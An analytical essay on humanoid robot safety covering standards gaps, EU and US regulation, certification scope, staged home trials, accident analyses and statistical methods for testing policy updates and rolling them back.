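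No published standard fully covers a walking robot in a warehouse. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal for a new standard, explains that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 excludes industrial settings.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, and it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out household robots and robots that travel only under an operator's control. A second part will cover fitting the robot into a particular workplace.

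Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, which points to completion in about mid-2028, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. The group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them. This suits a fast-moving field, but it makes the safety case more important. If the standard requires a robot to stop without a dangerous fall but doesn't say how, the manufacturer still has to show that its own method works.

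### Standards for homes

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for service robots in homes. According to ISO, a revised version sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots and adds material on functional safety. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, according to its catalogue, but Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that the revision was still unpublished.

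In North America, UL 3300 deals with hazards such as electric shock, fire and moving parts in robots that untrained people use. A robot can pass tests of its battery and wiring and still fall on someone, so a buyer needs to know which stability tests the certificate covers. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* calls stability the leading safety concern for humanoids and notes that no current standard fully addresses the risks of dynamic balance.

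The IEEE study group that Aaron Prather led spent 18 months on these gaps. Its report avoids defining "humanoid" because a definition based on a single characteristic would be too narrow, and one that counted every human-like feature would be too broad to be useful. Prather and Keller instead propose classifying robots by physical abilities, behaviour and use. Their example scale for movement distinguishes robots that stay upright when switched off, robots that must keep balancing, and robots that must also step. Two robots that look identical from the waist up could therefore need very different tests if one has wheels and the other has legs.

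The group also proposes that ASTM, a standards body, would lead on test methods, IEEE would lead on performance measures, and ISO would set the safety thresholds. For example, ASTM might specify how to push a robot and record its recovery, and ISO might specify how large a push it must withstand near people.

The report is less convincing on homes. It lists the top risks of general home assistants as privacy and cybersecurity, over-reliance, and limited abilities in cluttered rooms. The list omits physical injury, although the report warns elsewhere that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler. The report calls physical safety and predictable behaviour non-negotiable for childcare, but it treats childcare as a separate use. A robot that carries cups in a home with children should meet the stricter childcare demands, even if nobody bought it for childcare.

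### AI inside a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives assessors a way to decide how much scrutiny an AI component needs. It distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that cannot affect the function. It then groups AI technologies by whether existing standards are enough to show that they are safe, additional methods are needed, or no known method is adequate.

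A neural network that commands the arm needs no safety rating if a separate limiter overrides it to enforce the speed limit. The balance controller does need a rating, because the stop function fails if the robot falls over. If that controller is also a neural network, nobody knows how to establish its rating.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 develops this approach in separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it is published with less consensus than a full international standard. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) still listed the older report among the documents that Agility's Digit would be assessed against. A technical report contains guidance but no binding requirements, so anyone who claims that a robot "meets" it needs to explain what the assessor checked.

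### European law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, and replaces a 2006 directive. No harmonised standard yet fully covers the safety of walking humanoids, so companies will have to show compliance largely through their own risk assessments. The regulation excludes household appliances covered by EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, so a company selling a home humanoid must first establish which law applies to the robot.

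Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the regulation requires outside assessment for six categories, listed in a European Parliament summary. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Another is machinery with such systems built in, although only those systems need outside assessment.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also the far more common networks that stop changing once training ends. The everyday meaning of "evolving" favours the narrower reading. The argument for the wider reading is that a network for detecting children is just as hard to check when its weights are fixed as when it is still learning. A fleet of robots that receives new weights every month falls between the two cases.

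Under the narrower reading, a company could assess its own child detector without outside review. The EU's AI Act generally treats AI in a product as high-risk only if product law requires outside assessment, so this reading might also exempt the detector from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028 (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). The AI Act's rules for AI in other products start on the same date, and its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

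Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves a gap in workers' protection. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not contain. Their concern is justified, but the gap is only partial because the general safety requirements for machinery still apply in full, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes. The Machinery Regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within a defined task and movement space, which will be awkward to apply to robots marketed as able to do almost anything.

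The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI counts as one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, so AI intended solely for automation or convenience is excluded. A company could reasonably describe a cup-carrying policy as automation, even though the policy moves an arm that might hit someone. That description is harder to defend if the same network also keeps the robot upright during a protective stop.

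Liability law may put more pressure on companies than any of these definitions does. A revised EU directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence.

### The United States and China

American rules make employers mainly responsible for workplace safety. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* reports that the national standard, R15.06, adopts both parts of ISO 10218 and adds a third for companies that use robot cells, which ISO standards do not address. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, lists R15.06 among documents that are not OSHA regulations. But employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and Mehta (2025), in *Updated standard for industrial robots covers safety, offers clarification*, explains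 that the voluntary standard falls under that duty. An employer that ignored the standard would probably struggle to defend that decision after an injury.

No US federal agency approves a home robot before it goes on sale. Companies must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall. Much of the evidence about a robot's safety therefore emerges after people have bought it. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, wants the US to rely on voluntary, industry-led standards, and Le Fil Robotique notes that this would also serve Agility's commercial interests.

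China labels its compulsory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. A committee under its industry ministry published a framework for humanoid and embodied-AI standards in early 2026, with safety and ethics as one part. The framework organises the standards that experts are to write, so it contains no test that a robot can pass. Prather and Keller describe a forthcoming Chinese standard that would grade humanoids' "intelligence". A high grade would be weak evidence of safety, since a more capable robot may attempt more dangerous tasks.

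### What a certificate covers

A company can truthfully call its humanoid "certified" when an assessor has examined only one component. These are some common examples.

| Certificate or mark | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a safety computer | The hardware detects its own faults and rarely fails dangerously | Whether the software recognises a child |
| Performance level for a stop function | The stop signal gets through reliably | Whether the robot stays upright |
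| Certificate for a person detector | Detection under the assessed conditions | People and rooms unlike those in the tests |
| CE mark | The manufacturer declares that the product meets EU law | Whether an outside body has examined it |

None of the four assesses the learned policy. For example, Agility's stop functions for Digit reached PL d while the company still kept the robot behind barriers. A buyer should ask for the certificate itself and check which function, software version and operating conditions it covers, and which edition of the standard was used. If the certificate covers a computer but the sales brochure describes a safe robot, the safety case has to provide the evidence that the rest of the robot is safe.

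### NVIDIA's inspection lab

NVIDIA runs an inspection lab that prepares robots and components built with its Halos safety system for certification. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body that checks the competence of inspectors and certifiers, has accredited the lab. NVIDIA says that more than 40 companies take part and that six certification bodies, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise the lab as part of their process. Agility will use the lab to examine Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before an outside body decides on the final certificate.

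NVIDIA has a conflict of interest because it sells the computer and software that run the products it inspects. A strict inspection could delay a customer's launch and NVIDIA's own sales. Its inspectors may also share any mistaken beliefs its engineers have about how the chip fails.

Accreditation addresses part of this. ISO/IEC 17020, the usual standard for inspection bodies, allows a supplier to run one if it keeps inspection separate from design and sales. Laurie Locascio, who heads ANSI, said the accreditation confirms the lab's "competence and impartiality", but ANSI's own board granted it, so her statement adds no independent evidence. NVIDIA's announcement does not give the number of failed inspections, which would help show how strict the lab is.

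The arrangement also has advantages, because NVIDIA's engineers know the platform better than anyone and a fault costs much less to correct before certification than after it. TÜV Rheinland is separately inspecting the IGX Thor computer and the Halos software. The lab's work is easiest to defend as preparation for certification. A certifier that relies on it should repeat a sample of the tests itself, especially those that could expose a fault in NVIDIA's own parts, and the safety case should identify who ran each test.

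### Wait for standards, or deploy and learn?

Prather and Keller argue that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone uses them around the public or untrained people. Without one, each company chooses its own tests and pass marks, and customers cannot compare the results. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) adds that users currently bear the risk of injury and damage from falls, and that the lack of standards is one of the most often mentioned barriers to adoption. Waiting for a standard could therefore help the industry as well as bystanders.

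But it is unclear how long home use would have to wait. ISO 25785-1 may be published in 2028 but will not cover homes, and the revised ISO 13482 has spent over a year in its final stage. Standards also depend on experience. A committee cannot choose a sensible limit for falls per thousand hours until someone has run humanoids long enough to know what is achievable. Rules written too early could require tests that suit today's robots but miss the failures of later ones.

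Several companies plan within 18 months to sell humanoids that work without fences, according to *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026). In the article, Erikk Cass of iMerit, a data company, argues that robots have to learn from each unexpected situation and that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems for doing so. iMerit has an interest in selling such systems, but his argument counts against rapid deployment as much as for it, because a company without them will learn little from the accidents its robots cause.

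The risk of learning from falls depends on who is nearby. If 1,000 robots each work 1,000 hours a year and fall once every 10,000 hours, they will fall 100 times a year in total, whether they work in homes or behind barriers. The company learns the same fall rate either way if the floors and tasks are similar, but a robot can land on a child only in a home. Tests behind barriers, with dummies and in empty flats can therefore supply much of the evidence that standards committees lack, including stopping distances and the effects of pushes and heavy loads.

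Tests done before deployment cannot show how families behave around a robot after six months, when the children have started to hang toys on it and the parents have stopped watching. That evidence has to come from occupied homes, so the argument for deploying robots in order to learn is strongest for questions like this one. It justifies exposing people to the robot only as much as the question requires, and only if the company records what happens and shares it with the people writing the standards.

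## Staged release, home trials and re-testing after updates

A company that puts humanoids in occupied homes in order to learn is running an experiment on the people who live there. The number of homes should therefore grow only as fast as the evidence. Suppose $N$ robots each work $t$ hours, the upper bound on the fall rate is $\lambda$ per hour, and someone is within reach for a share $r$ of the time. If every fall within reach injures one person, the expected number of injuries is at most

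$$N\,t\,\lambda\,r .$$

After 3,000 hours without a fall, $\lambda$ is about one fall per 1,000 hours. With $r$ at 5%, a trial of 100 hours per home could cause up to 0.1 injuries on average in 20 homes and up to 50 in 10,000 homes. If the company allows at most 0.1 expected injuries per stage, each stage can add two thirds of the hours already completed. At that rate, it takes twelve stages without a fall to get from 3,000 hours to more than a million.

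### Agility's route through industry

Agility has so far kept all Digit robots at customer sites behind barriers. Claims Journal reports that the company operates in nine customer facilities and has logged more than 65,000 hours. The Robot Report more cautiously attributes the hours to "commitments across nine customer facilities".

The difference matters because a signed contract produces no operating hours. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor blog's reading of Agility's stock-market filing, counts only one customer-confirmed deployment, at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. That count seems too strict, since the same article notes that the parts maker Schaeffler has twice said three Digit robots work in its American plants. Agility's slides list eight Digits for Schaeffler and three for GXO. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary has contracted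 for seven, and three were being deployed in April.

At GXO, Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic bins) since 2024, with about 98% accuracy "while on-task". If that means 98% of totes ended up in the right place, roughly 2,000 were misplaced. A dropped tote causes a short delay behind a barrier, but on a shared floor it could land on someone's foot. Nexithon Technologies adds that nobody has published the hours per robot or the share of tasks that needed a person.

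Because of the barriers, the 65,000 hours include very few encounters with people. The hours are better evidence about balance, wear and stopping, but that evidence applies only partly to Digit 5, which has redesigned legs. Agility had built about ten Digit 5 robots by November 2026. It plans early access in the first half of 2027 and general sales at the end of that year. GXO's next two sites will use the older Digit 4.

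Daniel Diez, chief business officer of Agility Robotics, told Bloomberg that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". In the company's *Humanoid Robots*, co-founder Jonathan Hurst describes robots moving from industry into shop stock rooms, then onto shop floors, at first only at night, and much later into homes.

Hurst's best argument is that balancing robots will inevitably fall, so the first few thousand falls should happen where nobody can be underneath. He adds that a home robot must also avoid errors of judgement, such as running a clothes dryer with a pet inside, and that it is extremely hard to prove a robot won't make them. He thinks trust in the AI will come from millions of hours of testing in real deployments, and Agility has logged fewer than 100,000.

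Other large makers are also starting with industry. Boston Dynamics committed all its 2026 Atlas robots to a Hyundai robotics centre and Google DeepMind, and plans to add customers in early 2027.

Tesla began early production of its Optimus humanoid in California in October 2026. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the first customers would use it for industrial work. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expects outside deliveries around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla has to improve the hands and the AI, and make the robot durable enough not to wear out after a month.

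Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in-house. At 2,000 hours a year each, 10,000 robots would accumulate 20 million hours annually, far more than any humanoid company has reported. Most of those hours would count as training, because the policy would keep changing, and none would take place in a family's home.

### 1X's route through the home

1X designed NEO for homes from the start. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* describes the robot as light, soft to the touch and free of pinch points. This design is the strongest safety argument for starting with homes. Hurst expects useful industrial humanoids to weigh over 100 kg and stand about 1.83 m tall. If we model a falling robot as a toppling rod, one that size releases about 900 J, while one weighing 30 kg and standing 1.65 m tall releases about 240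 J. Even 240 J is far too much for a child's head, but the comparison suggests that a robot perfected for warehouses may have the wrong body for a home.

The second argument concerns data. Contrary Research, which studies private technology companies for investors, says 1X considers homes the best place to train a general-purpose robot because they are so varied. A warehouse robot can move totes for years without encountering situations that arise in homes, such as a pet on the stairs.

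According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers ordered 10,000 robots within five days of the launch in October 2025. By April 2026 the company was giving priority to its own staff, who tested new robots at home. It promised the first customer deliveries before the end of the year. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November. 1X planned to deliver mainly in the United States in 2026 and to begin elsewhere in 2027.

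Testing in employees' homes is a sensible intermediate stage because employees know the robot's weaknesses and can describe faults precisely. That knowledge also makes them a poor sample of customers. They may hesitate to report that their company's main product frightened their children, who did not choose to take part. *NEO Factory* does not report the number of homes, hours or falls, so outsiders cannot judge whether the results justify moving to the next stage.

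According to The Robot Report, the safeguards announced for NEO include zones it will not enter and blurring of people's faces. 1X presents both as privacy features, but a forbidden zone could also keep the robot away from a staircase or a cot, provided the robot's estimate of its own position is always accurate.

Teleoperation lets the company offer chores the policy cannot yet do reliably, and each session can supply training data. But it makes it hard to judge what the robot can do on its own. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in 2025, a person controlled it remotely for every task (Fortune, 2025).

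Figure's robots handled parts at BMW behind extra barriers, and its newer model completed 56% of trials in 30 rented homes. Renting homes let Figure test in unfamiliar rooms without putting a customer's family at risk, and other companies could usefully do the same. But these trials don't include the daily life that makes an occupied home dangerous.

Starting in industry is safer because a company can measure falls with nobody nearby. Companies also need to learn how families behave around a robot, which justifies trials in a few dozen closely watched homes, but not 10,000 deliveries in a year.

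### Decisions before each step

Before each step, the company has to decide what the robot may do, who watches it and what would end the trial. The decisions for the first ten customers' homes might look like this.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Carry laundry and closed containers, with no heat, blades, stairs or touching people |
| Speed | Hands at 0.25 m/s or less when anyone is within reach |
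| Supervision | One trained operator watches each robot whenever it moves |
| Withdrawal | A fall with someone in reach, or a failed stop, halts every robot with that software |
| Records | Software version, commands, sensor data, and whether a person was in control |

The task list may conflict with how companies sell their robots. In The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026), a 1X researcher says NEO can turn any prompt into autonomous action, even for tasks it has never seen. The examples include ironing a shirt, which involves a hot iron, and brushing a person's hair, which puts the robot's hand beside their eyes. Each task needs its own hazard analysis and trials. A robot that attempts whatever its owner asks has no meaningful limit on its tasks, so the company needs a list of permitted tasks that the software enforces. The company should add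 each new task only after testing it.

The supervision ratio, or number of robots per operator, determines how often a robot has to wait for help. Suppose each robot needs two minutes of help every hour. If one operator looks after ten robots, then when one robot calls for help, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of the other nine already needs it. With five robots, the chance is about 13%. A company should raise the ratio only after measuring how often calls overlap and how safely the robots wait.

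The company has to put the conditions for withdrawing the robots in writing before it releases them. A company with unfilled orders has a strong incentive to dismiss an accident as a freak event, so the person who can halt the fleet should not also be responsible for sales.

Incident reports should go to the outside assessor and, with private details removed, to the committees that write the standards. The reports should cover near misses as well as injuries, because the monitoring that Agility Robotics recommends after deployment can reveal unexpected conditions only if robots also record events that caused no harm.

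### Accidents and the tests that might have prevented them

Many of the best-known accidents with humanoids are known from short videos, which rarely show the cause. At a festival in China in February 2025, a Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid, lurched towards spectators behind a barrier before staff pulled it back. Whatever the cause, a push test would have shown how far the robot could travel while trying to recover its balance, and the organisers could have placed the barrier further away.

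Another H1 kicked and flailed violently in 2025 while hanging from a gantry. Its owner, a robot-fighting company called REK, said it had started a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the floor. This explanation is plausible because steps and shifts of weight don't affect a hanging robot's balance in the normal way, so the policy may keep making larger corrections. A simulation test that lifted the robot off the floor for a few seconds would probably have revealed the problem. A simple check that both feet carry weight before the policy starts would have prevented it.

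At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Many viewers concluded that a teleoperator had taken off a headset without disconnecting first. If so, a tester could have found the fault by having operators remove the headset at random moments while the robot was supported by a gantry.

The fall of an earlier Digit is better documented because Agility gave the cause, a lost connection to the robot's external safety controller. Unplugging the controller during a gantry test would have exposed the fault. Cheap tests that need no advanced statistics could have revealed all four of these faults.

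Agility Robotics concludes from demonstrations in which humanoids bump into or strike people that the robots' makers have not made safety a priority. A video alone cannot support that conclusion, because it does not show the hazard analysis or how many hours passed without an accident. Often it also does not show whether a person was controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from humanoid makers and found that only three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous.

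### After an update, the old hours count for less

Retraining can introduce new failures, as it did with the Go2, so a retrained policy counts as a new policy, and a tester cannot simply add its hours to the old policy's total.

The old hours still count for whatever has stayed the same, such as the motors, the battery and the stop circuit. For the policy, one option is to multiply the old hours by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With no failures before or after the update, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes

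$$\lambda_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{T_{\text{new}}+w\,T_{\text{old}}} .$$

Suppose the old policy ran for 65,000 hours and the new one has run for 2,000. Counting the old hours in full gives a bound of one failure in about 22,000 hours. Weighting them by $w=0.1$ gives one in 2,800, and ignoring them ($w=0$) gives one in 670. There is no formula for the right weight, so anyone who counts the old hours should also report the bound with $w=0$.

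Frequent updates limit how much evidence a company can gather about any one version of a control policy. If 500 robots each work 40 hours a week, the fleet completes 20,000 hours a week. If the company updates the policy every week, even a week with no failures would show only that the version fails less than once in about 6,700 hours. A company that wants stronger evidence has to update the policy less often or keep the safety-critical layers unchanged between updates.

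### Regression suites

A regression suite is a set of tests that a company repeats after every change to check that old faults have not returned. For a learned policy, a tester can build the suite from past failures.

1. After each fall, collision or near miss, save the sensor data and the robot's state from shortly before it.
2. Rebuild the situation in a physics engine, a world model or a test flat, and confirm that the old policy fails there.
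3. Add variations, such as a different floor, a heavier cup or a child who moves sooner.
4. Run the old and new policies many times in each version and compare their failure rates.
5. Keep some cases from the training team, so that the policy cannot simply learn the test.

Step 4 needs many runs because the same situation can end differently each time. If a policy still drops a cup in 5% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that 20 reruns will all succeed. It takes 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one drop.

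Step 2 is difficult because a recording of the original accident cannot respond to the new policy's movements, so the tester needs a simulation that reproduces the fault. If the old policy does not fail in that simulation, the simulation is missing something, and a pass by the new policy is little evidence that the fault is fixed.

Koetsier reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit thinks people should trust a company only if it can show this cycle of failure, learning and renewed testing. A polished demonstration reveals little about rare situations. But even a complete test suite covers only failures that have already happened, and the most dangerous fault in an update may be one that no earlier version had.

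### Running the new policy without control

In shadow running, the new policy receives live camera images and joint readings while the old policy controls the robot. The software records the new policy's commands but never sends them to the motors, so a company can test the new policy in thousands of real kitchens.

The simplest measure is how often the new policy's commands would have exceeded a speed limit or triggered the safety filter. If this happens twice per 100 hours with the old policy and 30 times with the new one, the company should stop the release. Other differences between the two policies' commands are harder to interpret, because even two copies of the same policy can produce different reaches for the same cup. The tester should first measure how much the commands differ between copies of the old policy.

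Shadow running shows what the new policy would do but not what would happen next, because the old policy still controls the robot. If the new policy would have turned left and the old one turns right, the next image shows the result of the right turn, so testers can't see whether the robot would have hit a glass door by turning left. The method is therefore least useful for the whole-body controller, whose next input depends on what it did a fiftieth of a second ago. The robot also needs enough computing power to run both policies without delaying the one in control.

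### How long a fleet takes to reveal a doubled rate

Suppose the fleet of 500 robots has one fall per 10,000 hours, or two a week, and an update doubles the rate to four a week. A single week with four falls is weak evidence that the rate has risen, because the old policy would produce four or more falls in about 14% of weeks.

After five weeks, the company would expect 10 falls from the old policy and 20 from the new one. If it raises the alarm at 16 falls, it has about an 84% chance of detecting the doubled rate and about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The same calculation works for other events.

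| Event | Old rate | Time with 500 robots | Time with 50 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3.5 days | 5 weeks |
| Fall | 1 in 10,000 hours | 5 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Contact above the pain limit | 1 in 100,000 hours | 50 weeks | Nearly 10 years |
| Serious injury | 1 in 1 million hours | Nearly 10 years | 96 years |

In every row, the worse policy causes about ten extra events before the count is likely to show that it is worse. That may be acceptable for near misses but not for serious injuries. A company therefore has to track warning signs that occur often and decide before the release which of them would halt it.

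The times above apply only if the old rate is known exactly and nothing else changes. But an update might go out just as schools close for the summer and more children are at home. To allow for this, the company can update a randomly chosen half of the robots and leave the others on the old version. Each half then collects fewer hours, and detecting a doubled fall rate takes about 18 weeks instead of five.

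Waiting for a fixed date also wastes time when an update is very bad. A sequential test can follow the score

$$S=n\ln 2-\lambda_0 T,$$

where $n$ is the number of falls since the update, $\lambda_0$ the old rate and $T$ the fleet's hours. Each fall adds 0.69 and each week without one subtracts 2. If the company withdraws the update at +2.94 and accepts it at −2.94, it will detect a doubled rate in about four weeks on average and a tenfold rate in about two days.

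### Release to part of the fleet and rollback

Starting with 50 robots makes a doubled fall rate slower to detect, but it limits the damage from a much worse fault. If an update makes each robot fall once every 100 hours, 50 robots working eight hours will have about four falls on the first day. Under the old policy, the same 50 robots would have had one fall every 25 days, so the company can stop the release that evening. If all 500 robots had received the update, there would have been about 40 falls that day.

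A company might send an update first to robots in its own test flats, then to staff homes, then to 1%, 10% and finally all of its customers' robots. The early groups have to include the difficult cases. If the company starts with its most enthusiastic customers, who may live in large, tidy homes, it won't learn how the update works in narrow, cluttered ones until every robot has it.

Each robot should keep the previous software version in storage so that it can be rolled back to that version without an internet connection. The matching failure detector and its threshold have to be restored too. A robot should switch versions only when it is sitting or docked, to avoid a conflict between controllers like the one on the AgiBot X2.

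Testers need to practise rolling back to the old version before the release, including on a robot with a nearly empty battery and one that loses its connection halfway through. The old version may not work with parts that have changed since, such as a new hand or new motor software. Rolling back also restores the old policy's faults. If the company made the update to stop the robot stepping backwards onto children, and the release turns out to be bad, it may be safer to keep every robot sitting down until a corrected version has passed its tests.
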